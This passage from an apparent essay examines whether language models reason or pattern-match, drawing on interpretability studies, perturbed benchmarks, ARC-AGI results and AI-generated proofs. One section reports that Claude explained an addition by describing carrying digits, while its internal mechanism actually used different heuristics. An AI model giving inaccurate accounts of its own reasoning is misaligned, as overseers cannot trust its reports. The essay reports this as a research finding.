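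Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely as an answer. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. On 226 − 68, several such neurons respond at once, each making 158 a little more likely. They call this a "bag of heuristics". It works much like the two rules of thumb for adding 478 and 256 in the opening section.

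Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The researchers also studied versions of another model, Pythia, saved at different points in training. The heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, and they developed gradually from there. Pythia showed no sign of switching to a general method, unlike the small network that learned modular addition.

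This is very close to how Yudkowsky described GPT-3. However, the carrying rule works on separate digits, and these models received whole numbers as single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues say that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives this some support, because it found that the way numbers are split into tokens affects how a network trained on addition represents them.

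Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add separately. Claude had learned the answers people write and the method they describe, but it didn't use that method to get its answer. On question (b), this is good evidence that a model can predict the trace of human thinking without reproducing the thinking. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak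 evidence about what it did.

The model also uses parts of this method in text that isn't written as an arithmetic problem. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a list of academic citations, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 would have appeared in 1960, so the model could get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to work out when an observation would end.

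*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, for example, the model adds 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 into February. It uses the same addition mechanism for hours and days of the week, and the researchers traced part of it to 28 neurons. Llama adapts a method it already has, whereas the small network of Nanda and colleagues had to learn clock arithmetic as a separate task. Because Llama's mechanism works for months, hours and plain sums, it isn't tied to one familiar kind of text. That supports a yes to question (a), even if the mechanism's parts are simple.

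### When heuristics add up to an algorithm

Heuristics and robust algorithms, which Nikankin and colleagues contrast, differ only in degree. Column addition with carrying, for example, is a robust algorithm, but it relies on a hundred memorised sums of single digits.

Claude's two routes can also combine into an exact method. If you know that a sum ends in 5, the possible answers are 10 apart, so any estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one. Such an estimate is easy to make for two-digit numbers, but for 100-digit numbers it requires getting nearly every digit right, which is as hard as doing the sum. The same two heuristics therefore form an exact algorithm for short numbers but are almost useless for long ones. A method of this kind would explain why GPT-3 could usually add three-digit numbers but not five-digit ones.

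An algorithm can also look like a bag of heuristics if it runs in parallel. Fast adding circuits in computer chips, for example, work out the carries for all columns at once instead of passing them from column to column. In decimal terms, they check whether some column to the right of each one sums to 10 or more, with any columns in between summing to 9. Someone who examined these checks one by one might take them for special cases, but together they give the correct carries for any numbers that fit in the circuit. A transformer also does much of its work in parallel, with a fixed number of layers, so even a correct algorithm inside one might look like a collection of heuristics.

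The important difference is that a chip's checks are guaranteed to cover every case, because they all follow from one short description. Nikankin and colleagues found no such guarantee in Llama 3. When the model got a problem wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant heuristics, but they didn't favour the right answer strongly enough.

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, proposes that a network is only a bag of heuristics, and that it generalises by combining them in ways that don't appear in its training data. If this is right, finding heuristics in a model doesn't settle question (a). Researchers would also need to find out how freely the model can combine them.

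### Steps that the model doesn't write down

Lindsey and colleagues tested one such combination by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that Claude first identified the state as Texas and then used that to get Austin, though they also found some sign of a memorised shortcut from "Dallas" and "capital" straight to "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

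They also found planning in poems. When Claude had to rhyme a line with one ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a planned word, and Claude ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, though their tools may have missed some.

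The most extensive evidence comes from newer and larger models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they measured how a small change in the internal activity affects the model's chance of producing that word, now or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. At any point, the lens can then list the words the model is most ready to produce, including words it never produces.

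In many tasks, these unspoken words named a step on the way to the answer. The researchers could then swap one concept for another and see whether the answer changed to match:

| Task | Concept swapped | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider for ant | 8 | 6 |
| A famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish for French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
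| Ending of a line to rhyme with "night" | Fight for light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| The opposite of "small", in Chinese | Big for long | The Chinese for "big" | The Chinese for "long" |

On 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in both Sonnet and Opus. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model works out the animal first, and that the swap didn't work just because the pattern for "ant" already contains some of the pattern for "6". In arithmetic, the lens showed Opus 4.5 working through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order, reaching 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, without writing out the steps.

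Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different processes in the model can use the same concept. They swapped the concept of France for that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all the answers changed to match China. Across 16 such tasks, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The successful swaps show the kind of flexible combination that question (a) is about, though it is far from universal.

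Other tasks didn't depend on these concepts. When the researchers swapped the concept of Spanish for French, the model still continued the Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. They then removed the ten most active concepts at each position, except those among the model's ten most likely next words. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. Its predictions of ordinary text changed much less than its answers to the two-step questions. It also did better on mathematical word problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

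This division helps explain why both sides of the debate can find evidence in the same model. Most next-token prediction seems to run on automatic processing, where you would expect to find memorised patterns. A smaller part of the model's activity supports step-by-step reasoning, and it matters most for the relatively few words that depend on such reasoning. However, Gurnee and colleagues ran these tests on post-trained models, so the results don't show how much of this comes from learning to predict text.

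On question (b), the steps in these examples are ones a person might take. Someone asked about the animal that spins webs would also think of a spider before giving the number of legs. But the Jacobian lens can only find concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, and these concepts account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted neurons into categories that people can recognise. Methods like these are much better at finding human-like steps than alien ones. Researchers discovered the trigonometric method for modular addition only because the network was small enough to analyse completely, which nobody has done with a large language model.

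## How models do on unfamiliar versions of familiar problems

Researchers also test models from the outside by altering problems the models can already solve. Some tests change a problem's surface but keep its structure, for example by giving a school word problem new names and numbers. A model that relies on shallow patterns should do worse on these. Other tests keep the familiar surface but change the structure, as in the altered doctor riddle that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

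A model can seem to reason better than it does if its training text contained the test problems, which researchers call contamination. To measure this, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public set of school maths word problems, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some families of models did several percentage points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

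A test's format can also make a model look shallower than it is. The model may reach the length limit before it finishes its answer, or be asked about the letters in a word it receives as a single token. Long answers are a particular problem because one mistake can make the whole answer wrong.

### Apple's altered school problems

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and had a program fill in new names and numbers, making 50 versions of each. Most models they tested did worse on the new versions. The drop was well under one percentage point for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and larger for several small open models.

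Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that chance could explain most of these drops. If a model gets 90% of such problems right on average, its score will typically vary by about 3 points from one set of 100 to another. They also pointed out that the new numbers tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder.

The results of a second experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* are harder to dismiss. The researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, about 32 for GPT-4o,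 and about 65 for the worst model.

These models seem to have learned that the numbers in a school problem are meant to be used. That is a shallow pattern, but children learn it too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 young pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them worked out an age from the numbers. Most could presumably have explained why that made no sense if someone had asked, so their answers to a school problem don't show everything they understood.

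### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), Apple researchers also tested the reasoning models of early 2025 on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but the same short procedure solves every size.

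The models solved small puzzles and failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle. The researchers suggested that it had seen few large river crossings in training. The lookup table theory would predict worse performance on such unfamiliar puzzles.

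Alex Lawsen (2025) responded in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude. He noted that the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve some river crossings that had no solution, since a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. He also argued that writing out the moves for the largest towers took more text than the models could produce, and reported that models did well when he asked for a program to print the moves.

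In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests and found that each side was partly right. When the river crossings were all solvable, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, or 255 moves, even when allowed to solve it in stages, which can't be explained by a lack of room to write out the answer.

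Small slips could explain much of it. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 127 moves without a mistake about 88% of the time, but the 1,023 moves for ten discs only about 36% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system that gave a small OpenAI model the procedure, asked it for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer was clearly ahead. The system solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The model could evidently apply the rule, and voting removed the slips, but the researchers had supplied the rule and handled the long plan themselves.

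### Puzzles with unknown rules

The procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi is widely available online, but ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, uses puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, such as every shape sliding down until it hits something. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

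Base models have always done badly on these puzzles, and as of March 2026 the newest ones still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. Models that reason before they answer do far better. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% on both versions by July 2026. A yearly contest allows only open systems that run without internet access. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the contest's best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

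Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the format. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, noticed that a model used ARC's standard number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The type of puzzle can be familiar even when the test puzzles are secret. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. GPT-3 had more than 2,000 times as many parameters. Nobody would call the small model a general reasoner, so a good score on the grids shows skill at finding one kind of rule.

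ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a bigger departure because the solver enters a simple turn-based game with no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without preparation, while every leading model scored below 1%. The test compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, and squares the ratio. A model that needs ten times as many actions as that player therefore gets 1% for solving a level.

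Hand-built help didn't carry over at first. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with software that people had designed for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. But scores without such help rose quickly:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
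| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The last two columns show how much the format matters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official setup discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action. A person who forgot their thoughts after each move would play badly too, however well they had understood the game. Chollet accepted settings that keep the reasoning, as long as a developer offers them to all customers and didn't design them for the test. The 7.8% score alone makes GPT-5.6 look much worse at learning new games than it was.

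ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. For question (a), this is strong evidence that models learn general procedures. It also counts against Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's expectation that models would be poor at working out the structure of a new world by experiment. Astra's performance comes close to an item on Ruthenis's list, a model that plays games well without training for them.

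However, the games are small and tidy, and OpenAI may have used many similar games in post-training. Base models did poorly on the much simpler grids, which suggests that next-token prediction alone doesn't produce this skill in a form that a model can readily use. On this point, the evidence still fits what Yudkowsky said about GPT-3.

### Sentences with their words replaced

Post-trained models can also handle extreme changes to the surface of ordinary language. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a passage with nonsense strings. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "if", and endings such as -ing and -ed. The strings were chosen at random, so they gave no hint of the words they replaced. They then asked models to translate the result into English.

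One test sentence was "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which on its own could describe almost anything a man might do to a thing. But when a model saw it in a longer passage of similar nonsense, it translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

The researchers attribute this to the way clues combine. In a sports article from the day of the test, a player had "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated as 88 receptions for 884 yards. The numbers and their arrangement suggest American football. Once a model identifies the topic, it can use information about football contracts to translate "a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose" as a one-year deal for $12 million.

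Another example was a Reddit post by someone wondering whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned it into a question about MSG, a seasoning, in a Chinese grocery in the United States. o3 got the shopping trip, the misleading shelf, the tasting at home and the conflicting advice right, but the food wrong. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", o3 wrote about a Dutch smoked beef sold next to the sandwich meats.

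Contamination is unlikely for posts that were only hours or days old, but harder to rule out for a passage about American law from a published paper. The researchers replaced every content word in the passage with "BLANK", and Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the point that federal law overrides state law. It also correctly named Massachusetts, although the prompt contained no hint of the state. It may have memorized the passage, or it may have drawn on text about a real Massachusetts dispute over tobacco advertising, since it wrote about cigarettes where the original had hearing aids.

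The translations also contain errors that a quick reader could miss. The writer of the sports article warned readers not to forget the player's seven years of "relative mediocrity", but Gemini turned these into seasons of "steady growth". The new sentence was equally fluent and kept the same structure, but it lost the writer's argument. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present these translations as illustrations, with the full results to follow, so the examples don't show how often models get the meaning right.

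A model also played *The Gostak*, a text adventure written in an invented vocabulary. The game responds to an unknown command with "That's not a dape I recognise", so a player can guess that "dape" means "command". Models had no web access and couldn't translate the vocabulary in advance, but after about ten minutes of play, one had worked out roughly correct meanings for a number of words.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is "a key ingredient" of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. They draw on the linguist Adele Goldberg, who argued that people learn a language as a large stock of patterns. Some are fixed, such as "kick the bucket", and others are frames that many words can fill, as in "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "he baked her a muffin". Someone who knows this frame can tell who received something even if every noun is new.

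This suggests that pattern matching need not be as shallow as the debate implies. The term is accurate here, but a pattern that survives the loss of nearly every content word isn't tied to the surface of the text. But the study shows only that such patterns can recover the gist of familiar situations, such as a contract or a trip to the shops. It doesn't show that they are enough for a long proof, where a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning would ruin the argument. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas acknowledge that people do mathematics with the help of notation, diagrams and language, which extend what they can do by matching patterns.

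The researchers also think the process is "a very human one", comparable to reading a blurred word from its context. This is less certain, because models do better than people on these texts, and the researchers don't know whether models have learned more abstract patterns or use the same ones more effectively.

### The unnamed city

In the nonsense texts, the model sees all the clues at once, but in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) scattered the clues across training. They gave OpenAI models extra training on the distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code, such as "City 50337". They then asked about the place without showing the model any distances or letting it write out its reasoning. The model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, such as what people eat there.

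A city's distance from Madrid places it somewhere on a circle around Madrid. Its distance from a second city usually leaves two possible points, and a third distance settles which is right. These distances appeared in separate training examples, none of which mentioned Paris as the answer, so the model had to combine them as training changed its parameters.

Training rewarded the model only for correct distances, not for naming the city. But a model that places the city correctly can predict every distance, including ones not in its training data. This is a small, controlled case of what Sutskever says about text in general. In the same study, models trained on individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased.

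The method often failed, especially with smaller models and more complicated hidden facts. The models had also learned a great deal about Paris beforehand. Training may have only made the code work as another name for Paris, which would have connected it to everything the model had already learned about the city. Benson-Tilsen made the same objection to the experiment with unnamed functions. The result is good evidence that models can infer hidden facts from their data, but it isn't evidence that they can form a concept nobody has given them.

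### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models answer questions that should be easy for them, such as counting coffee mugs. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, much as *GSM-Symbolic* did with school problems.

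The questions are harder for models than a random selection would be, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They chose the questions in May and June 2026, and by November the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the exam correctly on a single try. On the strict measure, which requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, those five averaged 85.8%, and all 18 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

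Humanity's First Exam and ARC-AGI-3 rank models differently. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports a strict score of 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, although the model leads on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3. Working out the rules of a new game and answering an easy question correctly every time seem to be separate abilities, or at least to expose separate weaknesses.

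Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include images. Among these errors, misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers and miscounting objects for 23%, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). More time to reason helped much less on questions with images than on text questions.

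Other recent tests suggest that models also fail for reasons other than perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions about pictures. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something the picture doesn't directly show, such as a hidden quantity or someone's intention, and 5% to abstract reasoning. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) found that models did best on questions about what was plainly visible and much worse when they had to combine several steps. On the worst type of question, one model scored 18%, less than the 23.5% it would have got by always giving the same answer.

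### Slips and missing procedures

A model that answers inconsistently may have no general procedure and be guessing, or it may have a procedure and sometimes fail to use it. Kelly and colleagues' results offer some evidence about which is true. The five best models solved every question at least once in four tries, so hardly anything on the exam was beyond them. But a model guessing between two plausible counts would also be right at least once in four tries about 94% of the time, so this result alone doesn't rule out guessing.

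GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% of individual answers right, and its mistakes were concentrated in a few families. If they had fallen at random across the exam, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978^16). It actually did so in 92.4%. In the remaining families, it got perhaps three in ten answers wrong. This looks more like a few specific weak spots than general carelessness.

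The models tested in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* shared weaknesses. When at least five models failed a question, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Independent mistakes wouldn't coincide like this. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people scored 93.3% on one of the tasks and no model scored above 7.2%, which looks like a missing ability. But models in the same study often judged the individual properties of a scene correctly and then failed to use them consistently, so failures within one test can come from either a missing ability or inconsistent use of an ability the model has.

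Giving a model another chance can help show whether it was capable of a better answer or lacked the information it needed. Voting corrected the small model's errors in the Tower of Hanoi, and extra reasoning helps with text questions on Humanity's First Exam. In both cases, the model could produce a better answer than its first. Extra reasoning helps much less when a model miscounts something in a picture, perhaps because it never extracted the right information from the image.

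People are inconsistent too. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas report that nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, yet adults often mistake numbers like 798 for odd ones. Many also agree that any three-sided polygon is a triangle, then leave out lopsided ones when asked to pick triangles from a set of pictures. They know the definitions but judge by how typical an example looks, and 798 looks less typical of even numbers because it begins with two odd digits. Inconsistent answers therefore don't prove that a model has learned only shallow patterns.

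This removes one argument against models but isn't evidence in their favour. A person who calls 798 odd can usually find the mistake by going back to the definition, but researchers have to test whether a model can do the same on each task. It is also unclear whether people would do better on the strict version of Humanity's First Exam. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time, though human mistakes probably cluster too.

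## What mathematical discoveries by AI show about depth

In their October 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a test that a shallow system would fail. Ngo imagined a later GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be ones it had read on the internet, or good ones that no economics professor had ever made. He said a system could make the first kind with a very good memory and a little talent for paraphrase, and might still be unable to do any science. Ngo thought the second kind was a very high standard, because he wasn't sure that most professors had ever come up with a new argument.

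Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was far from meeting that standard. When Ngo asked what a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence could do that GPT-3 couldn't, Yudkowsky suggested making sense at all, or inventing a handaxe without having seen one. He complained that many universities already produced papers that rearranged scientific sentences without adding to knowledge, and thought GPT-3 was even further from science than those papers.

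In the document he shared that September, Ngo predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems while still far from general intelligence, and he thought Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, but less so with an AI designing tiny machines that factories made of protein could build. He called the two tasks "legitimately different orders of problem".

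### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems and nine hours over two days. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano each estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. His rule for identifying the hardest problem usually picked problem 6.

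In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) calculated how much credit he and Yudkowsky would each gain if proved right. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit.

Yudkowsky won his bit in July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reached the same score. Both systems missed problem 6, which was consistent with Christiano's low odds on the hardest problem. A year later,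 AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had got full marks in the 2026 contest. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

One bit isn't much information, and Christiano had warned that the bet would reveal little about "deep facts about intelligence", because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. I think the way OpenAI won is more informative than the win. A commenter on the bet who had taken a silver medal at the Olympiad expected an AI to collect points with dedicated programs, such as one for geometry and another for certain kinds of equations. Wei said that OpenAI had instead used a model built for general reasoning, not a narrow method made for the task.

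### What AI proved in 2026

Unlike olympiad problems, open problems have no known solutions. According to Understanding AI, a language model settled a fairly famous open problem for the first time in May 2026. The problem was a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

That month Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams also published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best known methods took roughly *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The paper lowers it to 1.9992. The saving is tiny. Even without overheads, the new method would halve the work only once the list reached about 10^376 numbers. But the result disproves an assumption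 that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems are hard. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It is the first method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network and that makes no random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes them on his blog as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

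An internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem in December. The problem concerns infinite lists of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total, and rules, called operators, that turn one list into another. For example, one operator moves every number one place to the right and puts a 0 in front. It turns any list that begins with 0 into another list that begins with 0, so these lists form an invariant subspace, a part of the space that the operator never moves a list out of. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every reasonably behaved operator has an invariant subspace other than the all-zero list and the whole space.

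Claude built an operator with no invariant subspace. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction, which starts with finite blocks, where applying a rule repeatedly to a list of numbers eventually leaves only zeros. Every such block has an invariant subspace. If the rule shifts numbers to the right, for example, the lists with a number only in the last place form one. No finite stage can therefore be the operator Claude needed, so Claude joined the blocks into larger and larger systems, adding small disturbances along the way. The final operator is the one these systems approach.

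*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate programs rechecked the proof and all accepted it. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators with no invariant subspace in the 1980s, but on other kinds of space. In 2023 Enflo, a leading expert, posted a preprint arguing for the opposite of Claude's theorem, that operators on the spaces it covers always have an invariant subspace.

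### The idea behind the Riemann proof

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula gives an estimate of about 78,627, which is 129 too many, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error for primes up to *X* never gets much bigger than √*X*, which is 1,000 when *X* is a million.

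Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He described it as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove a simpler version of the hypothesis. Proving the simpler version requires showing that an equation doesn't have too many solutions in number systems with finitely many numbers.

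Stepanov's method uses a fact from school algebra. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, even if you count each root as often as it occurs. In (*x* − 2)³, for example, the root 2 occurs three times. If you can build a polynomial of degree 100 in which every solution of your equation occurs as a root ten times, the equation has at most ten solutions, because eleven would make 110 roots. For a given degree, the more often each solution occurs as a root, the lower this limit is.

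This is hard to copy for ordinary whole numbers. You can tell that 2 is a repeated root of (*x* − 2)³ because the curve is flat where it crosses zero, but a single whole number has no slope. Alpöge wrote that you would need "something like differentiating whole numbers". He had a toy version of the problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered Claude towards the equivalent situation in the real problem. This led them to try a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift corresponds to one more repetition of the root. Claude suggested making the chain √*X* lifts long, or a thousand lifts for the primes below a million.

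In the note, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge wrote that this one line would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and asked what else the length could have been. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he also admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The theorem doesn't depend on his summary, because several independent programs have checked every step.

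### How new the ideas are

In March 2026, the Fields Medallist Terence Tao told Patel that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis so much because they were pretty sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Alpöge's account sounds more like a new connection. Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument were both decades old, and the surprise was that one could serve the same purpose as the other.

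Other mathematicians have been cautious. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, contained many things that people had toyed with but not put together. He said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that his first impression of the November proof was that it had "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques.

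The form of the proof makes this hard to judge. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Claude's English description, which he decided not to release, ran to more than a quarter of a million pages. Datta reports that one team has already cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Most of the length therefore did not reflect the proof's difficulty, and mathematicians have a much better chance of working out what the remaining lines do.

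A smaller result is easier to assess because someone who knew the problem well could read the whole argument. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* reports on a test by Timothy Gowers, who gave the model open questions about the sizes of certain sets of sums. The model answered the first in 17 minutes by replacing part of a published proof with a more efficient component, one that was well known in combinatorics but not an obvious choice here.

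Gowers then asked the model to improve a result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT. Rajagopal called its first improvement a routine modification of his work. When Gowers asked for a much larger improvement, the model found a counterintuitive way to fit certain algebraic structures into a smaller range of numbers while keeping the properties that mattered, which reduced an exponential bound to a polynomial one. Rajagopal said the idea was "completely original" as far as he could tell, and that he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. He also noted that the rest of the proof used methods similar to his. Gowers contributed no mathematics, and judged the work a perfectly reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis.

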